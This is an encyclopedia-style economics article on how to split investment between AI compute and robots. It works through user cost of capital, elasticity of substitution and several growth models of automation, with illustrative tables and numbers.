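# Allocating capital between AI compute and physical automation

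## Two ways to invest, and how to compare their returns

Allocating capital between AI compute and physical automation means dividing investment between machines that do cognitive work and machines that do physical work. An investor with one more dollar can spend it on chips, which run AI systems that write software, design parts or plan production, or on robots, which weld, carry, dig and assemble. This choice matters more as machines take over work that people do now, because output then depends less on the number of workers and more on which machines people have built. Economists studied how to choose between assets long before AI, and most of that work applies here.

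Compute capital means chips and the data centres that house and power them, which firms use to train and run AI. Robot capital means machines of any shape that do physical work a person would otherwise do, such as a driverless forklift or a humanoid robot. Conventional capital means the buildings, tools and equipment that workers or robots use but that do not replace workers, such as a factory hall, a lathe or a road.

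The two kinds of investment differ in the work the machines do once they are running. Both are physical, since a data centre is a large building full of metal and cooling pipes, and it depends on chip plants and power stations. Some assets are hard to classify. A chip plant is industrial equipment, but *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI and growth from the research group Epoch AI, counts it as compute investment because it makes only chips.

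### What one more dollar adds

A production function gives the output of an economy or firm for any combination of inputs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the textbook version as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. They assume that more of either input raises output, that doubling both doubles output, and that each extra unit of one input adds less than the last if the other stays fixed. To analyse the choice between chips and robots, we have to split K into its three kinds.

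The marginal return is the extra output per year from one more dollar of a given kind of capital. Suppose a warehouse buys a $50,000 robot that moves an extra $30,000 worth of goods a year, a marginal return of 60 cents on the dollar. The tenth robot spends much of its day waiting for the same loading dock and adds only $5,000, or 10 cents on the dollar. Economists call this diminishing returns. A second dock would raise the tenth robot's return, because the marginal return on one kind of capital depends on how much of the other kinds is in place.

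That dependence varies with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In Trammell and Korinek's definition, if the relative price of an input falls by 1% and buyers respond by using 2% more of it relative to the other input, the elasticity is 2. Left shoes and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes just because they are cheap. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

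The return on more compute depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between compute and robots. Suppose output depends equally on the two, and equals 1 with one unit of each. If compute grows tenfold and the number of robots stays the same, output rises to about 4.3 with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to about 1.8 and can't exceed 2 however much compute is added. After the tenfold expansion, one more unit of robots adds about three times as much output as one more unit of compute if the elasticity is 2, and a hundred times as much if it is 0.5.

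Nobody has measured this elasticity for an economy full of capable robots. For automation in general, Jones and Tonetti calibrate a growth model to historical data and put the elasticity among tasks well below 1. They call the slowly improving tasks "weak links", which in their model are tasks that people still do. Applying their result to chips and robots requires the further, plausible assumption that physical work would lag behind cognitive work in the same way.

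Adjustment cost is the extra cost of expanding a stock of capital quickly. A firm that wants twice as many robots by next year pays for overtime, rushed tooling and scarce engineers, and bids against other firms that want the same things. In a common formula, the extra cost grows with the square of the expansion. For illustration, a firm that owns $100 million of machines might pay $11 million to add $10 million more in a year, but $75 million to add $50 million. *GATE* uses a curve of this form for non-compute capital and a steeper one for compute, partly because a chip plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production.

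Building slowly also means losing output. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) counts the computing that a data centre would have delivered during each month of construction as a loss, and calls the value of earlier availability a "speed premium". A builder therefore weighs the extra expense of building faster against the output lost by waiting, and the best pace differs between a chip cluster and a robot factory.

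### The equal-returns rule

The next dollar should go to the asset whose marginal return exceeds its required return by the most. The required return is what a dollar of capital must earn in a year to cover the return available elsewhere, wear, and the capital's fall in price. As money flows into the best asset, diminishing returns shrink its advantage, and eventually another asset is equally attractive. Investors who follow this rule keep investing until no asset's marginal return exceeds its required return.

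Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, based their accounting of the computer boom on the assumption that all types of capital earn the same return at the margin, after depreciation and other ownership costs. Otherwise, a business could raise its profits by moving money to the better asset. They acknowledged that this assumption won't fit every business all of the time. Adjustment costs are one reason. If a rush of orders raises the price of robots by 50%, a robot has to earn 50% more to be worth buying, so a gap in returns can last for years even if every business is investing sensibly.

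The switch point is when one more dollar earns as much in robot capital as in compute capital, after subtracting each one's required return. Before then, the rule may put nothing into robots. Trammell and Korinek show how this happens in a simple model they added in a 2025 revision, where capital is either equipment that helps workers or robots that replace them. While equipment is scarce, another dollar of it earns more than a dollar of robots. As equipment accumulates around a fixed number of workers, its marginal return falls relative to the value of additional labor, and at some ratio of capital to workers, robots become worth buying.

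Suppose, using their illustrative numbers, that equipment accounts for a third of output and a robot that can replace one worker costs $100,000. By their formula, robots become worth building once there is more than $50,000 of equipment per worker. If the robot's price halves, so does the threshold. Comparing marginal returns is enough in that model because both kinds of capital have the same ownership costs, but the ownership costs of chips and robots differ.

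### What a dollar has to earn

Economists call the required return the "user cost" of capital, and the usual formula goes back to work by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson in 1967. Johns Hopkins University's *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives it from an investor who can either leave money in the bank or buy a machine, rent it out and resell it later. The two must pay equally well. The rent therefore has to make up for the interest forgone, for the part of the machine that has worn out, and for any drop in what the remainder will fetch:

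Required return per dollar = return available elsewhere + yearly wear + yearly fall in price

Suppose money earns 10% a year elsewhere, and chips and robots both wear out at 10% a year. Suppose also that the price of new computing power of a given quality falls by 30% a year, and the price of an equivalent robot by 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but the last column of the table shows Oliner and Sichel's estimate for personal computers in 1997.

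| Cents per dollar of capital, per year | Compute (illustrative) | Robot (illustrative) | Personal computer, 1997 (Oliner and Sichel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return available elsewhere | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Wear and ageing | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Fall in price | 30 | 10 | 34 |
| Required return | 50 | 30 | 68 |

A dollar of compute must earn 50 cents in its first year, and a dollar of robots 30 cents. (These figures are slightly too high for a whole year, because the part of a machine that has worn away cannot also lose price. Counting at the year's end gives 47 and 29 cents.) Suppose the chips would earn 45 cents and the robots 35. The dollar should go to the robots even though the chips would bring in more money, because the robots would earn 5 cents more than they must and the chips 5 cents less.

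The same problem once confused the debate about office computers. Computer hardware earned a large gross return, but Oliner and Sichel (1994) found that depreciation offset so much of it that computers added even less to net output than to gross output. Between 1970 and 1992, they contributed only 0.16 percentage points a year to the growth of gross output.

Falling prices give buyers a reason to wait, since waiting a year would have saved them the 30 cents in the table. But past price falls also give them a reason to invest now, because a dollar buys more computing power than it used to and so can produce more. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* describes swift price declines as a powerful incentive to substitute computers for other capital and for labour. Prices can therefore fall steadily while the required return per dollar is high and the stock of chips grows rapidly.

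The 30% annual fall assumed for the price of computing power is close to the recent rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, which means the price of computing power fell by about a third a year over nine years. Earlier declines were steeper. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that logic chips of constant performance became 54.1% cheaper each year between 1985 and 1996. The 10% for robots is an assumption made only for the comparison, with no similar price data here to support it.

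A nine-year average can be a poor guide to any single year. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most of the market expected until late 2025 that rents for Nvidia's older Hopper chips would drop a lot as newer ones arrived. Instead, rents recovered in 2026, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. If investors expected chips to hold their price for a year, the required return on compute in the example would drop from 50 cents to 20 cents, below that of the robot. But a surprise shortage benefits people who already own chips, and it is weak evidence of what the next buyer should expect.

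Researchers and investors disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. Physical wear and loss of value are separate issues, since a chip in perfect working order can become worthless, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out. Where electricity is the limit, a data centre may earn several times as much per kilowatt by replacing old chips with new ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) responds to such concerns by arguing that owners can move older chips to less demanding tasks. Fortune (2025) reports a similar disagreement. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology firms would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro noted that better software can double or triple the performance of Nvidia's five-year-old A100.

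Both sides could be right about different data centres, since an old chip is worth keeping only where power is plentiful. The accounting schedule changes reported profits but not the economic cost. *GATE* puts the depreciation of compute at about 30% a year, but that figure already includes obsolescence as well as physical failure, so adding another 30% for falling prices would count the same loss twice and overstate the hurdle.

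### Returns that come later, or go to someone else

The example so far compares machines by what each earns this year. But an investor may buy an asset that earns little now if it raises later output enough. Training an AI model is the obvious case. The chips serve no customers during training, but they produce model weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The owner can then copy the weights onto any number of machines without training again.

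The equal-returns rule still works if the marginal return includes the present value of later output. In the example, a year of training on a dollar's worth of chips has a capital cost of 50 cents. Invested elsewhere at a 10% return, that 50 cents would earn 5 cents a year forever, so the training is worthwhile if it permanently adds more than 5 cents a year to output. But models go out of date, and if the benefit fades by 40% a year, it has to start at about 25 cents a year to cover the cost.

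Robots can have delayed returns too. A factory that loses money on its first thousand robots may learn how to build the next ten thousand cheaply. Trammell and Korinek raise the broader possibility that research needs information that only real economic activity generates. If so, a large population of automated researchers would eventually run short of it, and physical production would make compute more valuable. But delayed returns of any kind are much harder to observe than this year's rent, and an investor who is optimistic enough about them can justify almost any purchase.

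Some of the return may also go to people other than the investor. Suppose a laboratory could find a cheaper way to train robots to handle cloth, and the research would yield 40 cents a year per dollar to the economy. If competitors copy the method and the laboratory keeps only half of the gain, its private return is 20 cents. If it requires a return of 30 cents, it will turn the project down, although society would have been better off with it. A firm's own gain can also be larger than the gain in total output, as when it buys capacity mainly to take customers from a rival.

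Many of the models economists apply to this question avoid the problem by assuming a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses all investment to maximise people's welfare over time. The planner counts every benefit, whoever receives it. *GATE* uses a planner too, but has an optional setting that makes the planner undervalue research, as private firms tend to. Actual spending on data centres and robots depends on the returns firms expect to keep, so it can differ from a planner's choice even when firms forecast the technology correctly.

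## Growth models in which machines can replace all labour

If machines can do every job that people do, an economy can build its own workforce. It then has to decide how much to invest in new workers and how much in conventional capital. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work this out with a growth model that has only two kinds of capital. Output is

Y = A L^α K^(1−α)

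where L is the number of workers, human or artificial, K is all other capital, and A is a constant level of productivity. The exponent α sets how much output depends on workers: 1% more of them raises output by about α%. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.7, which is close to the share of income that workers earn today.

The economy saves a fixed fraction s of its output. It spends a share f of those savings on AI workers and the rest on other capital. Each AI worker costs c dollars and does as much work as an average person.

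### Why growth is fastest when f equals α

Suppose that AI workers and other capital wear out at the same yearly rate, δ. The two stocks eventually grow at the same pace, and the ratio of their values, cL/K, equals the ratio of spending on them, f/(1−f). For example, an economy that spends twice as much on AI workers as on other capital ends up with AI workers worth twice as much as its other capital. L also includes people, but their number doesn't grow, so they become a negligible part of it.

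Other capital grows each year by the savings that go into it, s(1−f)Y, minus wear. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, which is also the growth rate of the whole economy:

growth + δ = s(1−f) × Y/K

From the production function, Y/K equals A(L/K)^α, and the ratio of the two stocks gives L/K. Substituting both leaves

growth + δ = (sA / c^α) × f^α × (1−f)^(1−α)

Only the last two terms depend on f. Raising f slightly increases f^α at a proportional rate of α/f and decreases (1−f)^(1−α) at a proportional rate of (1−α)/(1−f). Growth peaks where these two rates are equal, at f = α. If α is 0.65, then 65 cents of each dollar of investment should go to AI workers.

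The best ratio of AI workers to other capital follows directly:

L/K = α/(1−α) × 1/c

This is the equal-returns rule again. One more dollar of AI workers adds αY/(cL) to yearly output, one more dollar of other capital adds (1−α)Y/K, and the two are equal at this ratio. If α is 0.7 and each AI worker costs $15,000, the best mix is one AI worker for about every $6,400 of other capital.

That mix applies in the long run, but the economy would start far from it. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States had about $390,000 of capital per worker in 2019. If an AI worker had cost $15,000 then, a dollar spent on AI workers would have earned about 60 times as much as a dollar spent on other capital. All new investment should have gone to AI workers at first, and the share α would have applied only after the shortage of workers had ended.

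The result f = α still holds under some complications. If AI workers wear out faster than other capital, the best share of spending is still α, but more of that spending replaces old machines. If the economy grows by 30% a year, and 30% of AI workers and 10% of other capital wear out each year, it would have a third fewer AI workers per dollar of other capital than if both wore out at the same rate. Construction delays slow growth but don't change the best share, even if they are longer for one kind of capital. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version with delays, an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by about 23% if investment takes a year to close half the gap between its actual and intended level. They call this reduction minor, which seems to understate it.

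The elasticity of substitution matters much more. The production function above has an elasticity of 1, so a fall in the price of AI workers changes how many the economy should buy but not the share of spending that should go to them. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of US estimates by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. Suppose it is 0.5 and the best share of spending on AI workers starts at 65%. If AI workers become a hundred times cheaper, the economy should have ten times as many of them per dollar of other capital, at a tenth of the previous total cost. Their best share of spending therefore falls to 16%. This makes the rule a poor guide when the price of computing power is changing quickly.

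### How much a wrong split costs

Suppose α is 0.65, growth at the best split is 30% a year, and wear is 10%. The table compares economies that each keep a different split permanently, with growth compounding continuously.

| Share of investment spent on AI workers | Growth plus depreciation, relative to the best split | Yearly growth | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% lower | 21% | 8 |
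| 50% | 5% lower | 28% | 17 |
| 65% | best | 30% | 20 |
| 80% | 6% lower | 28% | 16 |
| 90% | 20% lower | 22% | 9 |

Moderate errors in the split reduce growth only slightly, because near the best split an extra dollar earns almost as much in one kind of capital as in the other. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so extreme splits reduce growth much more. An economy that spent 99% of its investment on AI workers would have growth plus depreciation 62% below the maximum, since each new worker would have almost nothing to work with.

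This tolerance is useful because nobody knows what α would be in an economy of AI workers. A planner who guesses 0.5 when α is actually 0.65 loses less than two percentage points of growth a year. But if that loss continued for ten years, output would be about 16% lower than it could have been.

### What the share for workers leaves open

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000 per AI worker is now dated. They combined 2023 chip prices with Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and they assumed software as efficient as the brain. At that cost, an economy that saves a fifth of its output would grow by about 30% a year, ignoring depreciation. With Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second, they thought growth that fast was unlikely at 2023 prices.

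Trammell and Korinek use the same figure of 10^15 to estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, again if the software matched the brain's efficiency. They add that this capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. The world has about 10 million human researchers but many times more workers, so by this measure compute would still be very scarce if it could replace labour in general.

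The $15,000 also covers only chips and electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial spot-welding robot cost on the order of $100,000, but they leave robots out of the calculation because wider use could make them much cheaper. If every AI worker needed a robot body at that price, the cost per worker would be $115,000, and the growth rate in their formula would fall from 30% to about 7%. They list the cost of adequate robots among their open questions, and it is one of the most important.

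L counts complete workers, so the model fixes the share of investment that goes to workers (f = α) but not how to divide that share between chips and robot bodies. If α is 0.7 and every worker needs $15,000 of chips and a $100,000 body, then 9 cents of each dollar invested should go to chips, 61 cents to robot bodies and 30 cents to other capital. If only half of the workers need a body and each body costs $20,000, chips should get 42 cents and robot bodies 28 cents. Both splits satisfy f = α. Dividing the workers' share requires a model that treats thinking and physical work as separate inputs.

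### When each kind of capital suits only some tasks

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) comes closer to modelling the choice between chips and robots by giving machines particular uses. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) The paper divides work into many small tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 among them. At any moment, machines can do the tasks below some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest.

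In the simplest version of Korinek and Suh's model, any piece of capital can move to any task that machines can do, so there is nothing to allocate. In one extension, each unit of capital suits a single task, and nobody can invest in it until machines become able to do that task. This restriction hardly matters if automation advances slowly, because investors build the right machines as they go, but it matters a lot after a sudden advance. Korinek and Suh suggest the rise of large language models as an example, and they interpret the missing capital as compute. Right after the advance, there is no compute for the newly automatable tasks, so people continue to do them.

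At first, each new unit of compute takes over work from a person and earns what that person would have earned. Other capital earns much less, so all investment goes to compute. Workers who lose their tasks move to other tasks, and wages fall. The return on other capital rises because the economy now gets more of the work that complements it.

Eventually, compute has taken over all the newly automated tasks. Additional compute then only adds to tasks that machines already do, so its return falls sharply and no longer moves with wages, which begin to rise. Compute still earns more than other capital, so it continues to attract all investment. Once its return has fallen to that of other capital, investment spreads across all kinds of capital in proportion to the tasks each does.

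Both turning points depend on the amount of compute per newly automated task. Compute finishes replacing people in those tasks when this amount reaches the quantity of labour divided by the share of tasks that only people can do. Compute earns the same return as other capital when this amount reaches the quantity of other capital divided by the share of tasks that machines could do before the advance.

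Korinek and Suh start with an economy that has 1 unit of labour and 4.6 units of capital, in which machines can do 60.8% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution among tasks is 0.5. If an advance suddenly let compute do another 20% of all tasks (a figure chosen only for illustration) while labour and other capital stayed constant, their equations would give the following results.

| | Just after the advance | Compute has replaced people in the new tasks | Compute earns the same as other capital |
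|---|---|---|---|
| Units of compute | 0 | 1.04 | 1.51 |
| Yearly return on a unit of compute | 1.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Yearly return on a unit of other capital | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Wage | 1.40 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Output | 2.14 | 3.21 | 3.48 |

The first unit of compute earns almost nine times as much as a unit of other capital. The economy has to build compute equal to a third of its existing capital before anything else is worth buying. If it invested a quarter of its output and nothing wore out, this would take about two years. Compute's share of new investment would then fall from 100% to about a quarter, because compute does about a quarter of the tasks that machines can do.

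The sequence depends on other capital being plentiful. With these starting values, if the advance covered more than about 26% of all tasks, the return on compute would fall to that of other capital while people were still doing some of the newly automatable work. The sequence also assumes that all capital must earn the same return. If compute had to earn 20 cents more per dollar than other capital, as in the earlier example of chips and robots, investment should start to spread at 1.23 units of compute instead of 1.51.

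A more serious problem is that compute is less specialised than Korinek and Suh assume. The same data centre can be used to translate documents or write software. If existing chips can take on the new tasks, the shortage just after an advance is milder, and the period in which all investment should go to compute is shorter.

### A sudden advance in robotics

Korinek and Suh apply this result only to compute, but the same reasoning works for robots. Suppose that better control software suddenly lets robots do many physical tasks that only people could do before. Few suitable robots exist at that point, and each new one replaces a worker and earns that worker's wage. All investment should then go to robots until they earn no more than compute does. The best share of investment for robots can therefore jump from zero to 100% and later settle in between.

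How strongly investors should favour robots depends on how scarce labour is relative to capital when robotics advances. Suppose that, in the example, robots suddenly become able to do another 10% of all tasks once compute earns the same as other capital. The first robot earns only 2.1 times as much as a unit of compute, because the people who lost cognitive work have moved into the remaining tasks and lowered wages there. Returns become equal after the economy builds just 0.45 units of robots. But if the capital stock had tripled before the advance in robotics, labour would be much scarcer relative to capital, and the first robot would earn 19 times as much as a unit of compute.

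These numbers hold only if workers can move freely between tasks. If office workers can't easily become electricians, wages for physical work stay high after cognitive automation advances, and the first robots earn more than in the example.

### Automation that comes from outside the model

Korinek and Suh assume that the range of tasks machines can do expands at a given rate, in line with trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance. Spending doesn't change that rate, so a planner in their model buys compute only for the work it will do and can't hasten the arrival of capable robots by buying more. In another extension, they let machines do research, but the discoveries raise productivity in all tasks and don't widen the range of tasks machines can do.

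The model therefore offers only limited support for investing in chips first. In the example, all the money goes to compute first because the advance in cognitive work comes first. If robots had improved first, all the money would go to robots under the same equations. The model also excludes, by assumption, one of the main reasons to buy chips early, which is that AI research might bring capable robots sooner.

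In models of this kind, the time before robots take over physical work is also set by assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), for instance, assumes that physical tasks require more compute than cognitive ones, which results in a long period in which people still do the physical work.

In other models, investment can advance automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), spending to automate more tasks competes with spending on more capital. Further automation can finance itself if the extra saving it generates from non-wage income covers the rising cost of automating further. Investors in this model have a reason to fund the next stage of automation before it becomes cheap, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model they can only wait for automation to advance.

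### Resources that investment cannot expand

Chips and robots both need things that no amount of investment can create, such as land and minerals. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource of this kind to their model. As capital accumulates, the marginal return on all capital falls until it reaches the minimum that savers will accept, and capital then stops growing. They distinguish such resources from chip plants, which may be scarce for years but which investors can build more of.

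A fixed resource limits growth more when it accounts for a larger share of output. Once machines do all the work, ten times as much capital lowers the marginal return on capital by about a fifth if the resource's share is 10%, and by half if it is 30%. In this model, the returns on chips and robots fall in the same proportion, so the limit doesn't change which is the better investment. In practice, the two use different resources, so a shortage of land or metals might hurt robots and factories more than data centres, while a shortage of some material used only in chips would hurt data centres more.

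Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will stop growth soon. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and that share isn't noticeably rising. If it stayed at 5% after full automation, every percentage point of annual technological progress would support 20 points of long-run growth, compared with 1.5 points when capital earns a third of income, as it does now. But if other inputs can't easily replace natural resources, their share rises towards 100% as the economy grows, and growth eventually stalls.

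Erdil and Besiroglu look at physical quantities instead. By their figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They think limits like these are unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year, where "unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 33%. At that rate, though, data centres, factories and other buildings would cover all the habitable land in about 16 years unless the economy used land more efficiently.

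## Growth models in which thinking and physical work need each other

The simplest model with separate inputs for thinking and physical work leaves people out. Compute capital does all the thinking, robot capital does all the physical work, and output depends on both:

Y = [a(eC)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)R^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

C and R are the dollar values of compute capital and robot capital. The efficiency e is the amount of thinking each dollar of compute capital provides, so eC is the economy's effective compute. Efficiency rises when software gets more out of the same chips or when a dollar buys faster chips. The weight a sets how much output depends on thinking, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = (eC)^a R^(1−a), the same form that Erdil and Besiroglu used for workers and other capital.

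### How better AI changes the return on robots

The marginal return on each kind of capital is the derivative of Y with respect to it:

return on compute = a × e^((σ−1)/σ) × C^(−1/σ) × Y^(1/σ)

return on robots = (1−a) × R^(−1/σ) × Y^(1/σ)

Dividing the second by the first removes Y. If the two kinds of work have equal weights, this leaves

return on robots / return on compute = (C/R)^(1/σ) × e^(1/σ − 1)

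The term (C/R)^(1/σ) means that buying more chips raises the return on robots relative to chips, whatever σ is. The effect of better AI depends on σ, because the exponent on e changes sign at σ = 1. Better AI pushes investment towards robots if σ is below 1, where the exponent is positive, and towards chips if σ is above 1. At σ = 1, it has no effect on the choice.

This result comes from two opposing effects. If e rises tenfold, each dollar of chips does ten times as much thinking, which makes chips more attractive. But thinking also becomes more plentiful relative to physical work, so each unit of it is worth less, as in the earlier example of a tenfold expansion of compute. Together, these effects make chips a tenth as attractive as before if σ is 0.5, and about three times as attractive if σ is 2.

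The table starts from an economy with equal amounts of both kinds of capital, where one more dollar of either earns 50 cents a year.

| Yearly return on one more dollar | Compute | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| After e rises tenfold, σ = 0.5 | 17 cents | 165 cents |
| After e rises tenfold, σ = 1 | 158 cents | 158 cents |
| After e rises tenfold, σ = 2 | 329 cents | 104 cents |

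With σ at 0.5, chip owners would earn less after the improvement than before it, even though the economy's output would rise by 82%.

Better robots have the opposite effect. If a dollar of robots does g times as much work as before, e/g replaces e in the formula, so with σ below 1 an improvement in robots pushes investment towards chips. Progress has been much faster in AI so far. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, report that the price of getting AI to do a given task halves about every six months. They put the average industrial robot at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, which is a fall of about 5% a year. (Their source for the robot prices dates from 2021, so the last part of that decline was a forecast.)

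### Where the switch point lies

In the earlier example, the required returns were 50 cents for compute and 30 cents for robots. If investors keep buying until each kind of capital earns only its required return, a dollar of robots ends up earning 60% as much as a dollar of compute. With equal weights and e = 1, this happens when (C/R)^(1/σ) = 0.6, or C/R = 0.6^σ. Robots are therefore the better purchase once compute capital exceeds 0.77 times robot capital if σ is 0.5, 0.60 times if σ is 1, and 0.36 times if σ is 2.

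More efficient AI multiplies this threshold by e^(σ−1):

| Efficiency of compute (e) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 36 |

Suppose an economy is at the switch point with $77 billion of compute capital and $100 billion of robots, and σ is 0.5. If software then makes the chips ten times as efficient, no more chips are worth buying until the stock of robots reaches about $316 billion. After that, investors should buy both and keep the ratio of compute capital to robots at 0.24. If AI and robot prices kept falling at the rates Kording and Marinescu report, this threshold ratio would roughly halve every year.

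The thresholds also depend on how much capital earns above the required return and how fast robot prices fall, both of which are hard to know. In an economy short of capital, both kinds might earn far more than required, and the investor should compare the surpluses. If chips earned 100 cents and robots 80, each would earn 50 cents more than required, and the thresholds at e = 1 would rise to 0.89, 0.80 and 0.64. If the price of robots falls by 5% a year instead of the 10% assumed earlier, robots need to earn only 25 cents, and the original thresholds drop to 0.71, 0.50 and 0.25.

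The weights matter more. If thinking had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the original thresholds would rise to 1.5, 2.4 and 5.8. The weight has no direct counterpart in economic statistics, so the amount of compute an economy should have at a given moment is very uncertain. But whether better AI raises or lowers that amount relative to robots depends only on whether σ is above or below 1.

### When physical capacity lags behind

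Kording and Marinescu include human workers in a model of this kind. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where people or AI can do the work remotely, and a physical sector, where people have to do it in person. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector even though they take a lot of thought. Workers move freely between the sectors, using AI capital in the intelligence sector and physical capital in the physical sector. AI capital is effective compute, while physical capital is conventional capital. They assume that robots can't profitably replace people in physical work, because robot prices have fallen so slowly.

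In the baseline, the elasticity of substitution is 0.6 between the two sectors' outputs and 2.2 between people and AI within the intelligence sector. Because the first elasticity is below 1, adding AI can't raise output beyond a limit set by the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". Similarly, a restaurant with a perfect ordering system can't serve more dinners than its kitchen can cook.

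With the model's equations and baseline values, the returns to AI capital level off quickly. Output can't exceed 13.9 units, however much AI capital there is, if AI does all the intelligence work, everyone works in the physical sector, and the stock of physical capital is constant.

| AI capital | Output | Gain from doubling AI capital | Gain from doubling physical capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (the baseline amount) | 4.4 | 37% | 19% |
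| 90 | 9.6 | 13% | 37% |
| 900 | 12.6 | 3% | 47% |

At the baseline amount of AI, the economy gains more from doubling its AI capital than from doubling its physical capital. With ten times as much AI, it gains more from doubling its physical capital. Doubling one stock may cost more than doubling the other, so these gains alone don't show how best to split a dollar between them.

Kording and Marinescu's simulations mostly concern wages. With both capital stocks fixed, wages rise early in automation and then fall as displaced office workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital doubles every six months while automation proceeds over five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. With AI capital fixed, doubling physical capital makes wages rise more steeply and reach a higher peak. The model leaves out investors' responses, but Kording and Marinescu expect that investors would put more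 into physical capital, because each tool earns more when there are more workers to use it.

The simulations assume that physical capacity stays fixed, so the levelling off shows what happens when AI grows and everything else stays the same. It doesn't show what would happen if robots expanded physical capacity. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that robots might one day replace people in physical production, and suggest that the model would still work if its sectors were renamed a "machine domain" and a "human domain". That would preserve their results about wages, but chips and robots would then both belong to the machine domain, so the model could no longer be used to decide how to divide investment between them.

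They also offer historical evidence of saturation, of mixed quality. The highest earners have slightly lower cognitive ability than people who earn a little less. Research productivity has declined by 8% to 10% a year, according to a study they cite by Bloom and colleagues. Computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, despite enormous gains in performance. Only the evidence on computers is very relevant to investment. The decline in research productivity could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, which would happen even with unlimited laboratories and robots. The earnings of top executives depend on luck and family as well as ability.

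### When hardware becomes the bottleneck

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, divides the inputs to production differently. In the hardware–software framework he developed with colleagues, hardware is anything that performs a physical action, and software is the set of instructions that directs it. Cranes and computer chips are both hardware. The instructions may come from a human brain or an AI program. Neither hardware nor software is much use alone, so the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1.

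Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simplified version to study who would receive the income from an automated economy. Output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is all physical capital, including compute and robots, H is human cognitive work, and AI is software. G combines H and AI into a single cognitive input.

The outcome then depends on whether the economy can do without human thinking. While AI is only a tool, or can do some essential tasks but not others, human thinking limits output. As AI grows relative to people, its share of income eventually shrinks towards zero because the people it works with are scarce. Once AI can do every essential task, it can copy itself onto all the available hardware. Physical capital then replaces human thinking as the bottleneck and receives nearly all income.

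Suppose, for example, that physical capital and the cognitive input have equal weights and start out equal, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If the cognitive input grows tenfold and physical capital doesn't grow, physical capital's share of income rises from 50% to 91%. The share approaches 100% only if the cognitive input keeps growing faster than physical capital. Growiec and colleagues expect the two to grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case physical capital's share would level off below 100%.

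The transition may not be smooth. Growiec and colleagues note that the income share of AI software may soar before hardware becomes scarce. How far it rises depends partly on how many of today's machines AI could run. Much of the hardware AI needed would already exist if it could drive lorries and excavators using the controls built for human operators, but hardware would be scarce from the start if every machine needed replacing.

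This framework groups chips with robots, whereas the two-input model separates them, because Growiec and colleagues distinguish software, which anyone with a copy can run again at no cost, from the chips it runs on. Their result supports investing in both kinds of hardware once AI can do every essential task. It doesn't help with choosing between chips and robots, since K is the sum of the two. That would require splitting K into C and R, and the answer would again depend on how easily one can substitute for the other.

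### When compute can do physical work too

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that output grows at the same rate as compute in the long run, which seems to contradict intelligence saturation. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and literature are probably supplementary. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work and that each kind takes a fixed amount of compute.

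Suppose one unit of output requires one unit of thinking and one of physical work, and neither can substitute for the other. If a unit of thinking uses 1 unit of compute and a unit of physical work uses 4, the economy should use 20% of its compute for thinking and 80% for physical work. Doubling compute then doubles output without creating a bottleneck, because the economy can shift compute to whichever kind of work is in short supply.

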